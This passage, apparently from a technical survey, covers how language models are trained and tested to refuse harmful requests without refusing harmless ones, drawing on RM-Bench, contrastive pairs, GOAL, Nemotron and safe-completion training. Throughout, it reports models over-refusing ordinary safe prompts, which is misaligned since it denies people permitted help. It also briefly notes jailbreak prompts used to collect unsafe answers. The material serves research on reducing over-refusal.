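The responses also need careful grading. A program that looked for stock phrases counted "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal, and GPT-4 missed most partial refusals as a grader. The electricity company has similar trouble grading a response that declines to give the address but then names the street.

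### RM-Bench and tests of reward models

The natural way to test a reward model is on held-out action pairs. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 1,300 of them, covering chat, code, math and safety. In one pair, the correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates "superposition", and the wrong one changes only that word, to "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer wrong version 4.66.

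Every response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "normal" if both responses have the same style, "easy" if the correct response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" if the wrong response does. Guessing would score 50% on each type.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
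|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork had the best average of nearly 40 models but did worse than guessing when the wrong answer looked more elaborate. SOLAR had the opposite bias. These scores show how much style could distort a reward model in October 2024, but they are weak evidence about the best current ones.

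RM-Bench is less useful for testing a norm than you would expect from its chat pairs. For the 284 harmful prompts in its safety part, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model could pick the right response by recognizing which model wrote it. The other 157 safety prompts are harmless and the better response is the one that helps, so they do catch a reward model that always prefers refusals. A company testing its own reward model would learn more from pairs like the repaired one about 14 Mill Lane, with each response rewritten in several styles.

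### Passing a pair test by learning the editor's habits

Pair tests can overrate a model that was also trained on pairs, because it may have learned the editors' habits instead of the norm. Suppose the company's editors always made a request unacceptable by adding a sentence to the end of the customer's record. The assistant could learn to decline whenever it sees an extra sentence there. If the same editors write the test pairs, the assistant will score 100% on consistency, because only the unacceptable side has the extra sentence. If someone else writes pairs in which only a name in the middle of the record changes, the same assistant will treat both sides alike and score 0%.

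In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) fine-tuned older language models on the training sets of two negation benchmarks, and accuracy passed 99% on several parts of the tests. It was unclear from the scores whether the models had understood negation or had learned how those datasets were written. Tan and Blanco trained on a general inference dataset instead.

Some pair tests are harder to pass this way. CondaQA asks questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation, and about versions in which crowdworkers rephrased the negation, changed what it applied to, or removed it. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), the dataset's creators showed that a model could not solve it from the question, the type of edit or the negating word alone. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for CondaQA answered 54.1% of its questions correctly, but it answered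 a question correctly for every version of a passage only 13.6% of the time.

Test writers can also remove many traces of editing in advance. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens and have the same total length. The researchers drew 5,000 random selections of pairs about non-moral norms, such as etiquette, and kept the selection that best matched their moral pairs in length, edit size and edit position.

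A simpler test is a decoy. The company can ask its editors to add a harmless sentence in the usual place, such as a note that the customer has switched to paperless bills. If the assistant now declines to help the customer, it has learned the editors' habit of adding a sentence there.

### A protocol for comparing pairs with demonstrations

The company could divide its test into four groups:

| Test group | Example | What a failure suggests |
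|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training writers | A customer and a stranger ask for an address | The model has not learned the norm even in its familiar form |
| Pairs from new writers | The same norm, in pairs made from real messages | It relies on the training writers' habits |
| Edits that should change nothing | The stranger's message becomes polite | It responds to an irrelevant feature |
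| A norm left out of training | A customer and a stranger ask for hourly meter readings, which show when a home is empty | It has learned about addresses and not about privacy |

For the last group, every example about meter readings has to stay out of training. If the held-out norm doesn't follow from a broader principle, the prompt should state the norm for every model in the comparison. NormBank, by Ziems and colleagues, could supply everyday norms for this group. It includes contexts that reverse the usual judgment, such as a roller coaster, where yelling is acceptable, but its labels would need to be rechecked.

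The new writers should not see the training pairs or any model's answers. Keeping only the edits that the demonstration-trained model gets wrong would make the pair-trained model look better than it is. A new source of prompts alone is not enough. López-Ávila and colleagues generated their held-out pairs from a separate set of prompts but used the same procedure as for their training pairs, so the same traces of that procedure could appear in both.

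Edits that should change nothing need checking as well. Gupta and colleagues examined five automatic methods that reword a text to fool a classifier while supposedly preserving the text's correct label. On inference data, GPT-4 judged that three of the methods changed the correct label about 40% of the time. Running the unedited prompt several times also helps, because a model's answer may change without any edit. van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found that verdicts on everyday dilemmas flipped most often where models' verdicts already varied across repeated runs. Even so, the verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas stayed the same after superficial edits but flipped when the story's point of view changed.

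For each group, the company should report results for customers and strangers separately, along with consistency. Detecting rare violations requires repeated sampling, because an assistant that discloses addresses to strangers 2% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 50 test prompts without disclosing one.

The comparison model should start from the same checkpoint and train on demonstrations that match the pairs in number of responses and tokens. For 1,000 situation pairs, that means 2,000 demonstrations of similar length from 2,000 unrelated situations. For 1,000 action pairs, 2,000 demonstrations match the number of responses but not the number of situations. The company should therefore add a second comparison that trains for two passes on only the 1,000 acceptable responses from the pairs. This keeps the situations the same and the number of tokens roughly equal.

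Each method should get its own learning-rate search and several training runs. With 200 test pairs, a consistency of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be chance.

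## Teaching a model when to refuse and when to answer

Refusal is a useful norm to follow from data to test because a model can fail by answering what it should refuse or refusing what it should answer, and researchers have measured both. The fullest example comes from López-Ávila and colleagues, whose refusal training left Qwen3-8B refusing 74% of XSTest's safe prompts. Under their norm, which they call narrow-boundary safety, the assistant should refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same laws, elections and events. A general definition of harm isn't enough, because a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant could use the same model and need different boundaries.

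### From a topic to a set of refusals

The researchers' program divides politics into subtopics, and each subtopic into points someone might want to argue. It then writes requests in the voices of 38 invented characters, 10 moderate and 28 radical. The program produced about 40,300 harmful requests this way.

Qwen3-8B wrote its own refusals when given an added instruction to refuse, and a classifier called WildGuard checked whether each response was a refusal. After one attempt, 8,009 requests (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. Dropping them could remove the hardest cases, which the model answers even when told not to. The researchers instead retried with stronger instructions, which left only 79 requests without a refusal.

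SFT on these refusals raised the refusal rate on new requests for manipulation from 9.47% to 84.75%. The 74% on XSTest comes from the same model, so it had learned a much broader rule than its developers wanted.

### Adding harmless twins

To make a situation pair, a language model takes a harmful request and writes two new ones about the same event or institution. One is for facts, history or an explanation, and the other is for persuasion, incitement or propaganda. In a pair about the Australian Border Force and Australia's 2020 refugee policy, the harmless request is to explain what role the force played in carrying out the policy, and the harmful one is to argue that its enforcement was malicious. The target is a clear violation in 40% of pairs, a borderline one in another 40%, and a mixture in the rest.

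The two sides get different losses. Harmful requests get the ordinary SFT loss on a refusal. Harmless ones get a penalty for moving away from the frozen starting model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \sum_t \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token the model could write at position $t$. The penalty is zero if the model's predictions haven't changed. If the starting model refuses a harmless question 2% of the time and the trained model refuses it 33% of the time, the penalty averages at least 0.32 per response. The harmless twin therefore trains the model to keep responding as it did before, which works here because Qwen3-8B already rarely refused harmless questions. If a model started out refusing too many of them, the same loss would train it to keep doing so.

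In the main comparison, the researchers added 4,986 harmless requests from contrastive pairs to a training set with 32,405 refusals. They left out the harmful request from each pair, so each harmless request was matched only loosely, with the original harmful request it was based on. They then tested the models on 1,539 held-out pairs.

| Held-out requests refused | Without twins | With twins |
|---|---|---|
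| Harmless side | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful side | 91.88% | 87.72% |

With the twins, the model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. It also improved on whole pairs. The limits on consistency given earlier imply that it got both sides right in at least 83% of pairs with the twins and at most 67% without them. On this test, the twins make things worse overall if one harmful answer does more harm than about seven false refusals. In ordinary use, harmless political questions probably far outnumber requests for propaganda, which favors the twins.

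### How far the repair reaches

A second experiment used twins whose answers WildGuard had checked and included another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. All four training sets already contained 5,000 general examples of harmless requests with helpful answers.

| Model | Twins | Harmful side refused | Harmless side refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
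| Qwen3-8B | yes | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | no | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% |

Training on the contrastive pairs taught the model which political questions to refuse and which to answer, but it barely improved results on XSTest, whose prompts seem alarming in other ways. General examples were instead weak on political questions. A model trained on 5,000 of them still refused more than half of the harmless ones.

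When the researchers replaced general answers from an outside dataset with ones written by Qwen3-8B, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one training setup and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Unsafe responses rose modestly. WildGuard had checked only one of the two sets of answers, so either the change of source or the difference in checking could explain the improvement.

The main results come from one random seed. Rerunning three training recipes with a second seed changed the refusal rate on harmless prompts by up to 6.5 percentage points, far less than the effect of the twins. The study covers one topic, and most of it uses one model. WildGuard filtered much of the training data and also graded the refusals, so its mistakes could affect both.

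A missing comparison matters more for choosing between pairs and demonstrations. The researchers never tested adding 5,000 harmless political questions that were not matched to harmful requests, so the benefit might come from the topic rather than the matching. The held-out pairs also came from the same generator as the training pairs. In both examples the researchers show, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command. A model could do well on such pairs by refusing all political commands, including harmless ones like "summarize the main arguments about the 2020 refugee policy".

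### Does the match itself matter?

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It focuses on the harmless parts of harmful requests, such as "help me" and "create a video" in a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse such a request links both the harmful and harmless parts to refusal, and the researchers call the harmless parts refusal triggers.

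GPT-4o rewrote each training request to remove the harmful part while keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". Rewrites that GPT-4o refused to answer were discarded. After SFT on refusals alone, an uncensored Llama 3 model refused 100% of these harmless rewrites, up from 3.6% before training.

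Next, they trained models on refusals plus either 248 harmless requests built from the triggers or about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The table shows average results on five harmless benchmarks and three harmful ones for SFT, SFT in which the refusal follows a few words of compliance, and reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | Harmless refused: before | Generic | Matched | Harmful answered: before | Generic | Matched |
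|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 uncensored, SFT | 6.5% | 89.6% | 28.5% | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 uncensored, SFT | 3.9% | 67.5% | 28.5% | 85.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, SFT after a compliant opening | 13.8% | 57.3% | 22.2% | 48.7% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 uncensored, reinforcement learning | 6.5% | 34.9% | 16.2% | 83.4% | 2.8% | 13.3% |

The models trained on matched examples did much better with about a hundredth of the data, although they still refused more harmless requests than before training. They also answered more harmful requests than the models trained on generic data.

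The generic baseline looks unusually weak, however, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of matching. After SFT with Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school math problems, which doesn't normally happen when refusals are mixed with ordinary instructions. The researchers also detected refusals by keyword, which is unreliable.

A smaller experiment avoids the weak baseline. The researchers had GPT-4o reword the matched harmless requests to resemble the harmful originals less and less, then trained on the reworded versions. False refusals on Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, rose from 21.1% with the closest versions to 54.6% and then 60.3% with the looser ones. The success rate of harmful requests on another benchmark fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, so the looser versions made the model more cautious overall. This is still the best evidence here that closeness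 matters, because the harmless examples came from the same source and differed mainly in how closely they resembled the harmful ones.

The rewrites can also add a misleading cue, such as "legally", which could teach the model to answer any request described as legal.

### Separating the two kinds of request before training on refusals

Adding harmless examples changes what the model trains on. Another approach changes how the model represents the requests first. To see why this might help, consider one SFT step with learning rate $\eta$ that teaches the refusal $y$ for a harmful request $x$. Its effect on the same refusal for a harmless request $x'$ is approximately

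$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x') \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training the model to refuse one request makes it more likely to refuse the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) reports that a closely related measure of similarity, between harmful requests and harmless ones that merely sound harmful, stayed high throughout ordinary safety training.

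Contrastive refinement, the proposed remedy, adds a stage before safety training. It uses 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, taken from XSTest, and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset. A contrastive loss at a middle layer pulls the representations within each group together and pushes the two groups apart, with a stronger push on pairs that are harder to separate. The later layers stay frozen during this stage. The model then goes through ordinary SFT on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals.

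They also tried adding the same XSTest prompts directly to the SFT data. The table averages the four over-refusal benchmarks other than XSTest, which is excluded because the models had trained on it. "Safe" is the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe.

| Model | Harmless answered: plain SFT | Prompts added to SFT | Refinement first | Safe: plain SFT | Prompts added to SFT | Refinement first |
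|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 78% | 88% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 82% | 92% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Refinement made all three models answer more harmless requests with little or no loss of safety. But a language model judging general answers chose the refined 7B and 8B models over the plain SFT versions only 46% of the time, and the Llama model's accuracy on one science test fell from 45% to 39%.

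The comparison with SFT isn't quite fair, because the XSTest prompts made up only about 1% of the SFT data but a third of the prompts in the refinement stage. Giving them more weight in SFT might have narrowed the gap. The two groups of prompts also came from different datasets rather than forming situation pairs, so the model could have separated them partly by writing style. Using XSTest's own harmful counterparts to its prompts would have tested whether matched contrasts work better.

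In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined why over-refusal persists even when the training data include harmless requests with correct answers. They found that the gradients from harmful examples resemble one another and lie mostly in a few directions, so their effects add up. These gradients are also closer to the gradient for refusing a harmless request that sounds alarming than to the one for answering it.

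Their method, GOAL, finds those few directions and removes them from the updates for harmless but alarming requests:

$$\tilde g = g - V_k V_k^\top g$$

Here $g$ is the original gradient and the columns of $V_k$ are the main directions of the harmful gradients. The projection leaves the updates from harmful examples unchanged, so they can still make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. To counteract this, GOAL adds a contrastive loss on the model's final layer. GOAL reduced over-refusal by up to 14.03% more, in relative terms, than the next best method.

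### Refusals as rejected responses

All of these methods show the model an acceptable response for each situation, but none uses an unnecessary refusal as an example of what not to do. Action pairs can. NVIDIA included two kinds when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from December 2025:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe response, such as a refusal or a referral to a helpline | An unsafe answer |
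| Harmless | A helpful answer | A refusal |

The unsafe answers came from jailbreak prompts or from asking models directly and keeping the answers that a classifier flagged. The unnecessary refusals came from prompts that told models to refuse. Five open models wrote candidates for both sides, and NVIDIA picked one acceptable and one unacceptable response at random for each prompt. This makes it harder to identify the better response by recognizing which model wrote it. The pairs were part of the training data for a reward model that reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and scores them. NVIDIA used that reward model for RLHF.

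Like the reversed preference in the electricity company's pairs, the second row stops a reward model from succeeding by always preferring refusals.

NVIDIA took its harmless prompts from an existing safety dataset, so they may not closely resemble any of the harmful ones. A reward model could therefore still use a topic or an alarming word to decide which rule applies. Using both kinds of action pair with situation pairs like those of López-Ávila and colleagues would prevent much of this. The safety pairs were also a small part of Nemotron's training, so we can't tell from its final scores how much they helped.

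### Refusals that fit the request

The wording of the acceptable response also matters. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models learn stock refusals easily but also lose them easily. In their sample, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its responses to ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of them. A model learned a stock refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, which suggests it was memorizing a string and learning little about the request.

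Their alternative response explains what is harmful about the particular request and redirects the person. They trained three models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with either kind of response, then fine-tuned them on another 10,000 ordinary examples with no safety data. The table gives the share of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Stock refusals: after safety training | After more fine-tuning | Natural responses: after safety training | After more fine-tuning |
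|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Training on natural responses worked better at both stages in all three models, but it only slowed the loss of the norm. More than half of the outputs were still harmful after the extra fine-tuning.

They applied the same idea to DPO by sampling 50 responses per prompt from the model. The chosen response had to be safe and helpful, and the rejected one was usually the most harmful. Training on these pairs instead of the dataset's existing preference pairs lowered Vicuna-7B's harmful response rate from 7.6% to 3.5%. After further fine-tuning, the difference was smaller, 48.5% against 45.8%.

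Better wording did not make the Llama model refuse fewer safe prompts. It refused 9.6% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on natural responses and 9.2% after training on stock refusals. However, *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces false refusals partly to stock refusal phrases, so the effect of wording may depend on the data or on how the explanations are written. Explanations can also reveal harmful information. Under a strict standard, 5.2% of the natural-response model's answers contained specific, usable harmful detail, compared with 4.0% for the stock-refusal model.

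### The objection that refusing or answering is the wrong choice

All of this assumes that each request calls for either an answer or a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this is the wrong norm for many requests. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. A model that judges intent from wording can refuse an honest person who phrases a request clumsily and answer an attacker who phrases it carefully.

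Situation pairs have this problem too. If two requests differ only in that one admits to a bad purpose, the pair teaches the model to look for admissions. The same facts would be just as dangerous if the model gave them to someone who hid that purpose.

OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response. During SFT the model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers something else. In reinforcement learning, one score $s$ measures how well the response follows the safety policy and another, $h$, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

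$$r = h \cdot s$$

Invented scores for a question about how car thieves work show the effect:

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Overview with a little too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A flat refusal is safe but receives little reward. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, so a refusal that offers a good alternative can still receive a high reward when the policy rules out even an overview.

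OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with safe-completion training was safer when the person's intent was unclear. It was about as safe overall on harmless and malicious requests, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe responses to malicious requests, its helpfulness was more than a point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

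GPT-5 Thinking's failures were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI's helpfulness scale favors safe-completion training by design, because it gives a flat refusal the lowest score. As a more independent check, human reviewers compared the two matched models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

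How much this changes the choice of training data depends on the norm. When a stranger asks for a customer's address, no partial answer is safe, so the assistant still has to decline. Requests for political persuasion leave more room for a partial answer. An assistant asked to condemn the Border Force could give a neutral account of the criticisms and the government's replies. For norms like that, the most useful action pairs would contrast two answers, one that stays within the policy and one that goes slightly too far.
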